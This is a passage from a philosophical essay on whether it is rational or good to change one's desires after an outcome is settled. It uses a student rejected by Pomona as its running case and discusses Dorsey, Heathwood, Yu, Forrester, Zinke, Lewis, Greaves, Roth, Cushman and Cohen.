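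Heathwood next replaces the pill with further thought. Suppose that if Faith thought about her decision a little longer, she would come to prefer being a pilot, and would go on preferring it. She already has all the relevant information and can imagine both lives fully. Being a pilot would just start to appeal to her. As in Dorsey's case, she can either act on her present desire or do something that will replace it. So Dorsey seems to have to say that it would be a mistake for her to keep thinking. But few people would advise her to rush into becoming an astronaut before she changes her mind.

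Heathwood suspects that we find Dorsey's example convincing partly because we dislike mind-altering pills. He thinks two other features of the example may also distort our judgement. Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and some philosophers think that past desires count in their own right. Being an astronaut also seems a greater achievement than being a pilot, but a purely desire-based theory can't give that any weight.

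His last version removes all of these features. A man called Riesen has to paint his new house either white or gray. The paints cost the same and last equally well, neither colour is objectively better, and he has never had a view about the colour of his house. He imagines both and finds that he prefers white. If he thought longer, he would come to prefer gray. Whichever colour he picks, he will be glad of it forever, and he doesn't mind spending more time on the decision.

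Dorsey's principle implies that Riesen should pick white now. His desire for a gray house would exist only if he kept thinking, so it can't give him a reason to keep thinking. Heathwood finds this implausible and thinks it doesn't matter what Riesen does.

Heathwood is surely right about the paint. Whether he is right about Faith is less clear, because his changes also remove how much she cares about her aim, which may matter. Dorsey, who replied to Heathwood in *Response to Heathwood and Bradley* (2024), had discussed a similar case in his 2018 article, in which someone has a passing whim that can't be satisfied but could take a pill to want something achievable instead. He suggested that welfare scores might provide very weak reasons, enough to justify taking the pill when little is at stake. He also doubted that a preference represents what you value if you don't care whether you satisfy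 it or swap it for another. Riesen's preference for white might be like this.

Heathwood has another case that is harder for Dorsey and closer to the student's. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, while Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. At the moment he doesn't care about the weather, or about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, and will stay there for life.

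Steven should obviously take Drug C. But he will want to live somewhere cold only if he takes it, so according to Dorsey's principle that desire can't be a reason to take it. He also can't appeal to the frustration of longing for sunshine in Fargo, since he would have that longing only if he took Drug W.

Dorsey could say that it is indeterminate which drug Steven should take. In his 2018 article he accepts that what is prudent may be indeterminate when there is no fact, independent of the choice, about what a person's future ordering will be. That doesn't seem a good enough answer for Steven. The suggestion that scores provide weak reasons works better, because even a weak reason can settle the choice when no reason opposes it.

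But if Dorsey accepts this, his view also gives Dorst's student a reason to come to want WashU. The student can no more change his college than Steven can change his climate, and he would score higher if he wanted to be there. Unlike Steven, he already wants something else, but he can't get it. Even a weak reason could easily justify a weekend in St. Louis, though it might not justify a summer of hard work on his attitude.

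Heathwood therefore makes it hard to believe that existing desires always take priority over desires a person could acquire. Dorsey's view remains plausible for people who care deeply about an aim they can still achieve. Heathwood himself accepts that Dorsey's answer may be more intuitive.

### What else Faith might want

Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, offers another explanation of why Faith should become an astronaut: she would be better off. The story mentions only one of her desires, but a real person in her position would have others. She would probably want to keep the desires that make her who she is, as a lifelong Red Sox fan wants to remain one. She might want her life to be meaningful, and giving up a long effort at the last minute would make it less so. She might also object to changing her mind by artificial means. Most people wouldn't worry if they came to love classical music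 because their friends kept playing it, but they might if they learned that a drug had caused it.

In Yu's simple model, Faith's career desire has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep wanting to be an astronaut has a strength of 3.

| | Become an astronaut | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Career she wants at the time | +5 | +5 |
| Keeping her desire to be an astronaut | +3 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

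The pill could also give her an equally strong desire to *lose* her old ambition. Taking it would then be worth 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. If this new desire were twice as strong, the total would be 8 and the options would be equal. Yu accepts that Faith should then be neutral as far as her own well-being is concerned, though she might have other reasons to become an astronaut, such as self-respect.

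The −3 is right only if Faith's wish to keep her ambition still counts after she takes the pill. If the pill erases that wish, and only desires that people still have can affect their well-being, the −3 becomes 0 and taking the pill is worth 5. If the pill also gives her a new desire to have lost her ambition, taking it is worth 8, which makes the options equal even though none of her new desires is stronger than the old ones.

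Yu agrees with Heathwood about cases where no other desires are involved. If a small child wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and have that, she would be equally well off either way. Yu also thinks people can have good reasons to change their desires. A man who badly wants to be taller can't change his height, so he would be better off if he came to want to be the height he is.

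A rejected student is in much the same position as the man who wants to be taller. Yu's approach also helps explain why the change might be worse for some students than for others. A student who had planned a life in California since he was twelve might feel that he was losing part of himself, while one who chose Pomona from a brochure in the autumn probably would not.

### The desire machine

If satisfied desires are all that matters, it is hard to see why anyone should stop at one college. In *The Desire Machine* (*Analysis*, 2024), the philosopher Paul Forrester pursues this problem by imagining a machine that makes you want everything that happens. After it has operated on you, nothing frustrates you any more, but you also have no motivation to change anything, and you sink into lethargy.

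Forrester modelled the desire machine on Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives people whatever experiences they like but cuts them off from the real world. Most people think it would be bad for them to plug in, although hedonism seems to imply that it would be good. Desire satisfactionists can explain why it would be bad, because people want to *do* things in the real world as well as experience doing them. But the desire machine leaves people in the real world and satisfies every desire they have. Desire satisfactionists seem to have to recommend it, and so do hedonists, since it is also very pleasant.

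Sensible advice about what to want leads easily to the machine. If you could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby, wanting the hobby seems better because you are much more likely to satisfy that desire. By the same reasoning, the best desires to acquire would be those the world has already satisfied.

One way to resist is to require that new desires fit with old ones and make the whole set more coherent. Philosophers who take this approach think that people shouldn't, for example, want two contradictory things or want something while wishing they didn't. A student who comes to like WashU because his brother is there is building on something he already cares about, unlike someone who leaves the machine wanting every traffic jam and every war.

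Forrester has three objections to this answer. The first is that when people make their beliefs more coherent, new observations keep those beliefs connected to the world, but it isn't clear what would similarly guide changes to their desires. In earlier work, Dorsey suggested using people's judgements of lives they have lived. But each person has lived only one life, and anyone who had been through the machine would judge theirs to be wonderful.

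The second objection is that coherence is the wrong test. It rules out too much, because an adult's desires are not just a tidier version of what they wanted at five, and there is nothing wrong with that. It also allows too much, since Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires, and a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. A defender could reply that people grow up in small steps, each of which makes sense at the time, but a desire machine that worked slowly enough might also change people's desires in such steps.

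The third objection is that even if coherence shows that you shouldn't enter the machine, it doesn't show that your life would be worse afterwards, because all your desires would still be satisfied. Entering would be a mistake even though it would make you better off, as on Dorsey's view of Faith.

Forrester prefers to say that some desires are more "fitting" than others. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and admiration is fitting when its object is admirable. Similarly, he thinks that desires represent their objects as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object is desirable. Satisfying a more fitting desire adds more to your well-being. If *f* is how fitting a desire is, the theory becomes

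$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied}} f_i\, s_i$$

Many of the desires the machine gives people are unfitting, such as the desire for all the injustice in the world and the desire for things never to change. Forrester concludes that the machine lowers people's well-being.

But this doesn't quite follow from the formula. Suppose a woman has 20 satisfied desires, each with a strength of 1 and a fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 16. If the machine adds 100 satisfied desires of the same strength but a fittingness of only 0.1, she keeps the original 16 and gains 10, for a total of 26. To show that the machine is bad for her, Forrester needs to show either that unfitting desires subtract from her total or that her lethargy will deprive her of enough good things later. The second seems likely, since she will never start another project, but then the machine is bad mainly because of its side effects.

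Appealing to fitting desires also means giving up what many people find attractive about desire satisfactionism, which is that nothing outside a person's own desires determines what is good for them. Forrester accepts this, but thinks the loss is limited because what is desirable can differ between individuals. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. Similarly, WashU could be more desirable for a student with a brother there than for one without. Desire satisfactionists who don't accept this loss can still say that our intuitions are wrong and the machine would be good for us, as some hedonists say about the experience machine.

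### Why not rewrite everything?

One reader of Dorst's essay made a similar objection, that if it is rational to become happier by changing what you value, you needn't bother learning to like a college. You could just rewrite your utility function and have unlimited happiness without ever doing anything again.

Part of the answer is that an artificial agent can set its utility to the maximum without enjoying anything, but Dorst's argument depends on changes that really make an outcome better for the person. These changes are usually limited and take some work.

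His argument also covers only outcomes that are already settled, so it doesn't support wanting whatever happens. Someone who wanted whatever happens would have no reason to study for an exam or leave a burning building.

That leaves a more careful rewrite of people's desires, in which they come to want everything they can't change and keep their other desires. They would still study and run from fires, but they would also be glad about every massacre in history. If this made them happier and had no bad effects, neither a hedonist nor someone who held the simplest desire theory would object on their behalf. Both should probably admit that the change would be good for these people, if it were possible.

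Other people can accept Dorst's conclusion about WashU without going that far. If it matters whether a desire is fitting, wanting to live near your brother is very different from wanting a massacre to have happened. Yu's approach gives another reason to stop short, because most people don't want to become someone who is glad about massacres. But this reason applies only if that desire survives the rewrite, or if the new satisfactions don't outweigh it. So the reader's objection counts against the claim that more satisfaction is always better, however you get it, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with a student who has found some good things about his college and is pleased to be going there.

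### Changing what other people want

If people can benefit from having their desires changed, perhaps we should sometimes change each other's desires. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* (in *Utility, Progress, and Technology*, 2021) considers this question under preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right thing to do is whatever satisfies people's preferences most overall. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, you could give her an apple or make her want the banana. The second method looks much worse when Ben is starving and someone suggests making him want to die instead of feeding him.

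Zinke thinks changing someone's preferences is sometimes right. In one example, Ann is your teenage daughter, who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help. You could encourage her to take up painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. In another, Ann has grown up and is planning a honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so they can't both get what they want unless one of them comes to prefer the other's destination.

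But people often don't want anyone to interfere with their preferences. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to talk her out of it. Zinke replies that you should change this second preference first, and then her wish to be a pop star, so that you never violate a preference she still has. This seems too easy, because by the same reasoning a doctor could treat an unwilling patient by first giving him a drug that made him willing, which would remove his objection without answering it.

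Zinke takes seriously a more general version of the problem, in which a "preference adjustment machine" could delete everyone's unsatisfied preferences and give them the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine would make Ann thrilled that it is even. Preference utilitarianism seems to imply that we should put everybody through this machine, even against their will.

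Zinke considers a principle that would avoid this, which is to satisfy people's existing preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. It has sensible results in most of these cases. Faith can still become an astronaut, so nobody should slip the pill into her coffee. Pomona has turned the student down, so his parents can reasonably spend the summer pointing out what is good about St. Louis.

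Preference utilitarians have difficulty explaining why existing preferences should come first, because they care only about how much satisfaction there is, and the machine produces more of it. Zinke suspects that the real reason has to do with autonomy, or with people shaping their own preferences, and doubts that preference utilitarians can accommodate this. Autonomy is easier to respect when the person who wants the change is also the one who will undergo it. The student can decide for himself to give WashU a chance, but his parents need to think about whether they are manipulating him.

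## Is the new valuation a false belief?

Even if it would be good for the student to come to like WashU, he may have to fool himself to do it. In April he thought Pomona was the better college for him, but by May he thinks WashU is. Neither college has changed, and he hasn't learned much about either. If he was right in April, he seems to be wrong in May.

Dorst accepts that people who come round to an outcome sometimes distort their beliefs about it, but denies that they must. Whether the student has distorted his beliefs depends on whether his valuation is a desire, a forecast of enjoyment or a judgement of worth.

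### Can a desire be mistaken?

The Humean answer is no, at least for basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, illustrate how desires differ from beliefs with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective then records the margarine as butter, that mistake is in her notes.

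Anscombe pointed out that it would be ridiculous for the man to fix his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. The student seems to be doing much the same with Pomona and WashU. But the student can't go back to Pomona the way the man can go back to the shop. And if the man came to like margarine and put it on a new list, nothing on that list would be false.

MacIntosh draws a similar contrast. Someone who adopts a belief for money, without evidence for it, breaks the rules for beliefs, however useful the belief is. But MacIntosh can find no rule against changing a basic preference when the change is useful. People's preferences have to be coherent at any one time, but they don't have to match their earlier ones.

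Gregory Kavka regarded such changes as self-corruption. MacIntosh agrees when people get their new preferences by believing whatever suits them, but not when their beliefs stay in line with the evidence. Suppose the student wanted to go to Pomona for the sunshine. He acquires a false belief if he persuades himself that St. Louis is as sunny as California, but not if he just comes to care less about sunshine.

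A desire can also rest on a misunderstanding. Schwarz discusses the finding that people are more willing to put 1,000 lives at risk when they hear the alternative described as "500 will die" than as "500 will survive". He suggests that they haven't fully understood what the outcome involves. If so, the fault is epistemic even though it affects what they want. Similarly, if the student likes WashU when his mother calls it two hours from home, but not when his brother calls it too far to go home for dinner, he may not fully understand how far away it is.

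### Desires that represent things as good

Some philosophers think that even basic desires can be mistaken, because to want something is to see it as good. Forrester's idea that desires can be more or less fitting belongs to this tradition. On this view, making yourself want something because the desire would be useful looks like deliberately misreading the evidence.

MacIntosh replies that facts about what is good wouldn't explain why things matter to us, since a person can believe that something is good and not care about it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that desires are beliefs about what is good, but less of a problem for those who compare desires to perceptions. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows that it is straight, so how things look can differ from what we believe and still be misleading.

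In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to argue against identifying desires with beliefs. He rejected the claim that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it would be good. In a simple version of his argument, a student who has not yet received any letters thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he will go to WashU (*A*) and a 60 per cent chance that going there would be good (*G*), and he treats the two as independent. If a good outcome is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, going to WashU has an expected value of 0.6, so his desire matches his belief so far.

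A reliable friend then tells him that at least one of *A* and *G* is true. This excludes the possibility that he won't go and that going wouldn't have been good, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. He should now be more confident that going would be good. But how much he wants to go depends on how good it would be *if he goes*, and the friend has excluded none of the possibilities in which he goes:

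$$P(G \mid A \text{ or } G) = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad P(G \mid A) = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

His belief has risen to 0.75 and his desire is still 0.6, so they can't be the same thing.

The argument depends on how we measure desire. The philosophers Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek point out that someone who identifies desires with beliefs might escape it by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. The argument is also weak once an outcome is settled. If the student is certain that he is going to WashU, the probability that going is good and the probability that it is good *if he goes* are equal, so his desire and his belief could rise together.

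So Lewis gives the student only limited help. The student's better defence is that a desire for WashU is mistaken only if there are facts about what is good for him that don't depend on what he wants.

### Forecasts that come true because you believe them

"I will be happy at WashU" may be a self-fulfilling belief, which becomes true because someone believes it.

William James described a climber who can escape from a mountain ledge only by jumping. He will make the jump if he believes he can, but will hesitate and fall if he doubts it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a more exact version, in which Bob is about to leap across a chasm and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed.

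The rule that belief should follow the evidence doesn't help Bob decide what to believe, because his evidence supports 90 per cent confidence if he knows he is 90 per cent confident, and 20 per cent if he knows he is 20 per cent confident.

He could instead try to have the most accurate belief. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the leap succeeds and 0 if it fails. Bob's expected inaccuracy is

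$$x(1-x)^2 + (1-x)x^2 = x(1-x)$$

This is 0.25 if he is 50 per cent confident, and 0 if he is certain of success or certain of failure. Both certainties are therefore perfectly accurate, although he will die if he is certain of failure. Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, concludes from James's case that believing either way is epistemically permissible. If so, the climber can choose the belief that saves his life and be no less epistemically rational.

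The student may not be so lucky. Suppose the table shows how much he would enjoy WashU, out of 10, for three different forecasts.

| His forecast | Enjoyment if his forecast has a gradual effect | Enjoyment if his forecast affects whether he joins in |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |

In the middle column, each extra point of optimism adds half a point of enjoyment. A forecast of 8 makes him happier than a forecast of 6 would, but it is still false, because he ends up at 7. Similarly, John Doe's confidence would help him but would probably still be misplaced. In the last column, he joins clubs and makes friends if he expects at least a 7, and keeps to his room otherwise. Either forecast, 6 or 8, would then come true, and he can choose between them as the climber does.

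It would be easier for the student to improve his time at WashU first and raise his forecast afterwards. This is close to Dorst's reply to the charge of distortion. There was a fact about how enjoyable Dorst's evening at the musical would be, but he could change it by listening to the soundtrack. Once he had listened, he had good evidence for a higher forecast. Similarly, a student who has visited St. Louis and made plans with his brother can reasonably expect a better time there than he did before.

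Dorst thinks the women in Brehm's experiment may have done something like this. A woman who has chosen the toaster might resolve to eat more toast, which makes the toaster more valuable to her, so her higher rating needn't be an error. He notes that this explanation works if the women were rating how much they wanted each item *at the time*. If they were predicting how much they would want each item once they had chosen it, they should have taken the extra toast into account from the start.

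This suggests the mistake is sometimes in the earlier valuation. Suppose the student would enjoy WashU at 6 if he didn't come round to it and at 8 if he did, and in March there was a 50 per cent chance that he would. He should have forecast 7. If he said 6, he was too pessimistic in March, and there is nothing wrong with his saying 8 in May once he has come round. People may often be too pessimistic in this way, since Gilbert and Ebert's photography students didn't foresee that they would like their prints more if they couldn't swap them.

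### One false belief that makes others true

Greaves gives another example, which Konek and Levinstein discuss at length. Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out.

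If Emily believes what she sees, the best she can do is be 50 per cent confident about each of the other ten children, which gives a total inaccuracy of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies that the first child exists, she is completely wrong about one child but can be completely right about the other ten, for a total inaccuracy of 1. Someone who cared only about the overall accuracy of Emily's beliefs would apparently have to recommend the denial, which looks absurd.

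The student could be similarly tempted to convince himself that St. Louis was as sunny as California. He might then arrive in a better mood, and several of his other hopes about college might come true as a result.

Konek and Levinstein respond by distinguishing *adopting* a belief, which is an act, from *having* one, which is a state. We judge acts by what they cause, but beliefs by how well they fit the world. So denying that the child exists might make Emily's beliefs more accurate overall, but having that belief would still be epistemically irrational. They add that if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is good because it is true, and causing the light doesn't make it any better.

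Roth thinks Konek and Levinstein go too far in ignoring the effects of holding a belief. Suppose all the evidence suggests that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you don't believe it, and you know you don't. You then have excellent evidence for "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it". But you clearly shouldn't believe this, because believing it would make it false. Roth argues that Konek and Levinstein's view implies that you should.

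Roth proposes instead that you should believe what it would be best to believe. A belief is better if it would be true once you held it, but not better because it would cause *other* beliefs to be true. On this view, the climber may believe that he will make the jump, but Emily may not deny that the child is there. The student may forecast an 8 if the forecast would come true, but he may not hold his belief about the sunshine.

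Roth treats desires in the same way, so he disagrees with MacIntosh. In one of Roth's examples, someone will help you to want the right presents later if you first want a present that is plainly a pile of mud. Roth thinks there is a sense in which you still shouldn't want the mud. But if WashU, unlike the mud, would be good for the student once he wanted it, Roth's rule doesn't count against his wanting it.

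### The life he didn't have

The student's relief about Pomona is harder to defend. His belief that he would have been less happy there can't be self-fulfilling, because nothing he believes in St. Louis can affect how happy he would have been in California.

Dorst's reply about the musical doesn't help either. The student can make WashU better for himself, but this doesn't make Pomona any worse. That he grew to like WashU is some evidence that he would have grown to like Pomona too. Suppose that in March his enjoyment would have been 6 at WashU and 8 at Pomona, and that he tends to gain 2 points by growing fond of wherever he is. He is right to expect an 8 at WashU by May, but he should also think that he would have had a 10 at Pomona. He makes a mistake if he compares his new forecast for WashU with his old one for Pomona, or lowers his forecast for Pomona to feel better.

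He might be deceiving himself. In *Self-deception and pragmatic encroachment*, Gao gives the example of Marco, who has seen his son bully other children and has been told about it several times by a teacher. Marco so wants his son to be kind that he still believes it. Most philosophers and psychologists think such beliefs are epistemically irrational.

Some philosophers think that practical considerations can affect what it is rational to believe. For example, engineers choosing a metal for a spacecraft may need more evidence that it is safe if lives depend on it. But Gao points out that this concerns the harm of being wrong, which is different from the harm of believing something painful. Marco would suffer if he believed the truth about his son, and the student might suffer if he believed he had missed a better college. Being wrong about Pomona would do the student very little harm, because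 he can no longer go there. So even on this view he has no special reason to depart from his evidence.

He could reasonably have no opinion about how happy he would have been at Pomona, since he has never lived there. That might be enough to stop him pining for it. But Gao notes that people can also deceive themselves by refusing to form an opinion when they have strong evidence, so he can't always avoid an unwelcome conclusion this way.

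### What people can learn from their own choices

The third possibility is that the student has changed his judgement of how good WashU is for him. If he has no new evidence about the college, this looks like a clear distortion. Dorst replies that people's choices can themselves be evidence.

Dorst gives the example of an acquaintance he calls Charlie, who was friendly and generous. Dorst could remember only good things about their meetings, but he liked Charlie less and less, and eventually started avoiding him without knowing why. Years later, other people told him that Charlie was unreliable and insincere, and had treated some people badly, especially women. Dorst thinks part of his mind had noticed something he wasn't aware of. It made sense to look for reasons for avoiding Charlie, because there were some.

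This applies Cushman's theory, which starts from the fact that instincts, habits and social norms affect what we do, often in useful ways, without our reasoning about it. For example, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because of a taboo. Most of these foods contain toxins, although the women don't know exactly which are dangerous or why. A woman who notices that she avoids a particular fish might conclude that it is dangerous, and then decide not to feed it to her baby either.

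Her conclusion gives a false account of why she avoided the fish, since she was only following a norm. But it is true of the fish and improves her later decisions. Cushman therefore thinks rationalisation is a "useful fiction". He compares it to inferring the beliefs and desires that would best explain an action, given how plausible those beliefs were beforehand.

We can put rough numbers on Dorst's case. Suppose that one in ten people who seem as nice as Charlie are bad friends, and that Dorst would find himself avoiding 60 per cent of the bad friends and 20 per cent of the others. Once he notices that he is avoiding Charlie, the probability that Charlie is a bad friend is

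$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25$$

Dorst's own avoidance of Charlie is good evidence that Charlie is a bad friend, but Charlie is still probably fine. If Dorst had been just as likely to avoid good friends as bad ones, the probability that Charlie is a bad friend would have stayed at 10 per cent.

Some choices contain no useful information. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the right, but gave other reasons for their choice. A shopper who concluded that she had found a better pair would be wrong. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in a commentary on Cushman that people in such situations may then pay more for the same product in future.

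In another commentary, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg doubt that rationalisation is right on average outside the settings in which our instincts and customs developed. Their examples are complicated pension plans and stock trading by algorithm. Choosing a college seems to be another, since most people do it once, at eighteen, and can't have learned reliable habits from doing it before.

### A rejection is not a choice

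Even if Cushman is right about choices, his theory doesn't explain why Dorst came round to WashU after a rejection he didn't choose. The rejection letter may have revealed what the admissions office thought of him, but it couldn't reveal anything he unconsciously knew about the college. The choices he did make, such as putting Pomona first, suggest that he preferred Pomona to WashU. Accepting WashU's offer suggests at most that he preferred it to his backup colleges.

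Kristin Laurin and William Jettinghoff come closest to this problem in their commentary on Cushman. They study "system justification", people's tendency to see the society they live in as better than it is. Here too, people seem to come to like something they didn't choose. Laurin and Jettinghoff suggest that people may be explaining their own inaction. Someone who has never protested against unequal pay might decide that it isn't so unfair after all, because that would explain why they stayed at home.

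Dorst might similarly be explaining why he hasn't taken a year off and reapplied to Pomona. But Laurin and Jettinghoff's suggestion implies that people will stop defending a situation once they have tried to change it, even if they failed. Dorst had tried to get into Pomona, and he still came to value WashU more. He could also have explained his inaction by the drawbacks of waiting a year, without thinking any better of WashU.

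The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn offers an explanation that doesn't require a choice. He accepts that rationalisation is common and useful. But following the psychologist Elliot Aronson, he thinks that its purpose, at least in cases of cognitive dissonance, is to protect people's belief that they are good, competent and stable, rather than to give them knowledge. In his view, when something threatens this belief, people unconsciously change their attitudes to remove the threat.

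This fits the student's relief well. A rejection from his favourite college suggests that he wasn't good enough. If Pomona would have been wrong for him anyway, the rejection hardly matters. Quilty-Dunn's account also seems to predict that he would turn against Pomona less if it had rejected him by lottery, since losing a lottery is no evidence about his ability.

The two accounts may be right about different cases. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue in their commentary that what Cushman describes happens mainly when people don't already have strong attitudes, and that when they do, the process protects whatever they are most committed to. Dorst's feelings were vague about Charlie but not about Pomona. So Cushman's theory may explain why Dorst was right about Charlie without giving us much confidence that he was right about Pomona.

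A belief that protects someone's self-image could still be useful. The Harmon-Joneses think people often benefit from committing to a decision and carrying it out without hesitating, whether or not the beliefs that support it are true. Thomas and Sarnecka go further, arguing that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate. Both points support the claim that rationalisation is practically rational, but neither is evidence that the student's new judgement is true.

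Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest a way of telling when someone's reasoning has gone wrong. In their commentary, a cashier accidentally gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he deserves to lose the money because he is careless and once sold her a damp newspaper, but she would think it wrong for anyone else to keep it. Her desire for the money distorts her search for reasons. If someone showed her that one of her reasons was bad, she would find another.

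The student could test whether his reasons for preferring WashU are real. Suppose he thinks WashU is better for him because his brother is there, and then his brother transfers to another college. If he becomes less sure about WashU, his brother's presence was probably a real reason for his judgement. If he immediately decides that being independent will be good for him, it probably wasn't. In that case he shouldn't put much trust in his comparison of WashU and Pomona, though this wouldn't show that WashU is worse.

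### True beliefs and a misleading picture

The student might have no false beliefs about either college and still have a distorted view of them. It is true that his brother is at WashU and that home is two hours away. But Pomona also has small classes and sunshine, and he may have stopped thinking about those advantages.

Suppose he knows 20 equally important facts about which college is better for him, ten favouring each. Over the summer he thinks about eight of the facts that favour WashU and two that favour Pomona. All ten of these beliefs are true, but if he goes by what comes to mind, WashU will seem much better. His mistake is to treat these facts as a fair sample of what he knows. If he remembers that he has been looking for good things about WashU, he should expect to have found more of them, and shouldn't conclude much from the eight-to-two count.

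Dorst mentions experiments in which people preferred information that supported their decisions, especially when they couldn't reverse them. That makes practical sense, since bad news about a settled outcome is often useless. Avoiding new information is also less obviously an epistemic fault than ignoring something you already know. If the student never opens an email about WashU's class sizes, his beliefs may still follow the evidence he has. But he should be less confident in them, because he knows he has avoided evidence that might have changed his mind.

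Selective attention can also lead to false beliefs. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak argue in their commentary on Cushman that people facing a hard choice, such as which college to attend, distort their view of the options until one seems clearly better. Reasons for the favoured option come to seem stronger, and reasons against it weaker, mostly without people noticing. This usually exaggerates a small preference rather than reversing one, and it happens largely before the decision. A student who keeps thinking about the short drive home may come to believe that it matters more to his happiness than it does.

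He still doesn't have to think about WashU's faults as often as its virtues. Someone at a musical can listen to the songs and forget about the uncomfortable seat without believing the seat is comfortable. Attention helps us enjoy things as well as judge them, and a student who already has a place at WashU mostly needs to enjoy it. But if a younger cousin with offers from both colleges asks him which is better, he should try to remember what he liked about Pomona.

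## Does having something give you reasons to value it more?

If a student thinks better of WashU in May than he did in April but has learned nothing in between, he can't point to anything about the colleges that has changed. Four years later, he has lived in St. Louis, made his closest friends there and become a somewhat different person. If he now values WashU more than he did at eighteen, he may be responding to these new facts. He could then defend his valuation without mentioning how much happier it makes him.

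### Things people wouldn't swap

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. One of his grounds is "personal value", the value a thing has for someone because of its special relation to that person. His example was an old pencil eraser that he was fond of but didn't think especially valuable. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a woman who could buy a more beautiful wedding dress but keeps her own because it is the one she wore at her wedding.

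She can value her dress in this way without misjudging the other one. Similarly, suppose a WashU graduate could magically exchange his four years there for four slightly better ones at Pomona. He could refuse because he would lose his friends, while accepting that Pomona would have been better. Parents would refuse to exchange their child for a cleverer one, and would be appalled by the offer. But someone who received a toaster this morning has no such reason to refuse a slightly better one this afternoon.

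Cohen also thinks that valuable things have "particular value" as the particular things they are, regardless of anyone's history with them. Pugh and colleagues test this idea with a case in which Michelangelo could make an even better statue than *David*, called *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its rare material. Cohen would keep *David*. In a second case, there is enough material for both statues, but as soon as Michelangelo finishes *Eve*, he announces that he could replace it with something better still. The case for keeping *Eve* seems much weaker, even though it already exists, as *David* does. Pugh and colleagues conclude that a shared history usually gives people stronger reasons to keep a thing than its mere existence does. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that even people who want to maximise value can explain many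 of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself.

Relying on history also helps with a problem that Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, raises for particular value. Suppose that an existing thing, *x*, gets a bonus of Δ(*x*) on top of its ordinary value. Replacing it with *y* is then worthwhile only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

Suppose a woman's old guitar is worth 5 and every existing guitar gets a bonus of 2. She shouldn't replace it with a guitar that doesn't exist yet and is worth 6 without the bonus, because she would lose 7 and gain 6. But if she does replace it, the new guitar then exists and gets its own bonus, so it is worth 8, and she should be glad of an exchange she had reason to regret in advance. A third guitar, worth 7.5, would have been a good replacement for the old one but isn't for the new one, so she also has no reason to correct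 her mistake by switching to it.

These results are less strange if the bonus comes from playing the guitar. The new guitar then has no bonus on the day it arrives, and she can still exchange it for the third. If she keeps it for ten years, her wanting to hold on to it is not so odd.

### Does the attachment come first?

History might matter only because it makes people attached to things. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose view Nebel (2021) discusses in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks people have reason to preserve the valuable things that they themselves value, and that valuing something in this way requires being acquainted with it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, speaks instead of familiarity, which comes in degrees. Someone who spends a few weeks rebuilding a car's engine can become deeply familiar with the car, while someone absorbed in work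 might live in a house for years and hardly become attached to it. Once people are attached to something, even an eraser, losing it hurts, which gives them a reason to keep it.

This explains why people should keep what they are attached to, but not why they should become attached in the first place. If the student has a reason to cherish WashU only because he already cherishes it, he didn't have that reason before he started.

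The philosopher R. Jay Wallace takes a stronger view in his *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016). He agrees with Niko Kolodny that love is a response to the value of relationships, so standing in the right relationship to someone is sufficient reason to love them. This fits parents and children well, and it also fits the graduate and his friends. Nobody has such a relationship with a toaster, and it is less clear that anyone can have one with a university.

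Nebel thinks that some things, most plausibly people, are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve them when this is good for them. This gives us reason to care about a newborn child even before any history has built up. But everyone has this reason, so it doesn't explain why the parents should care more than other people do.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

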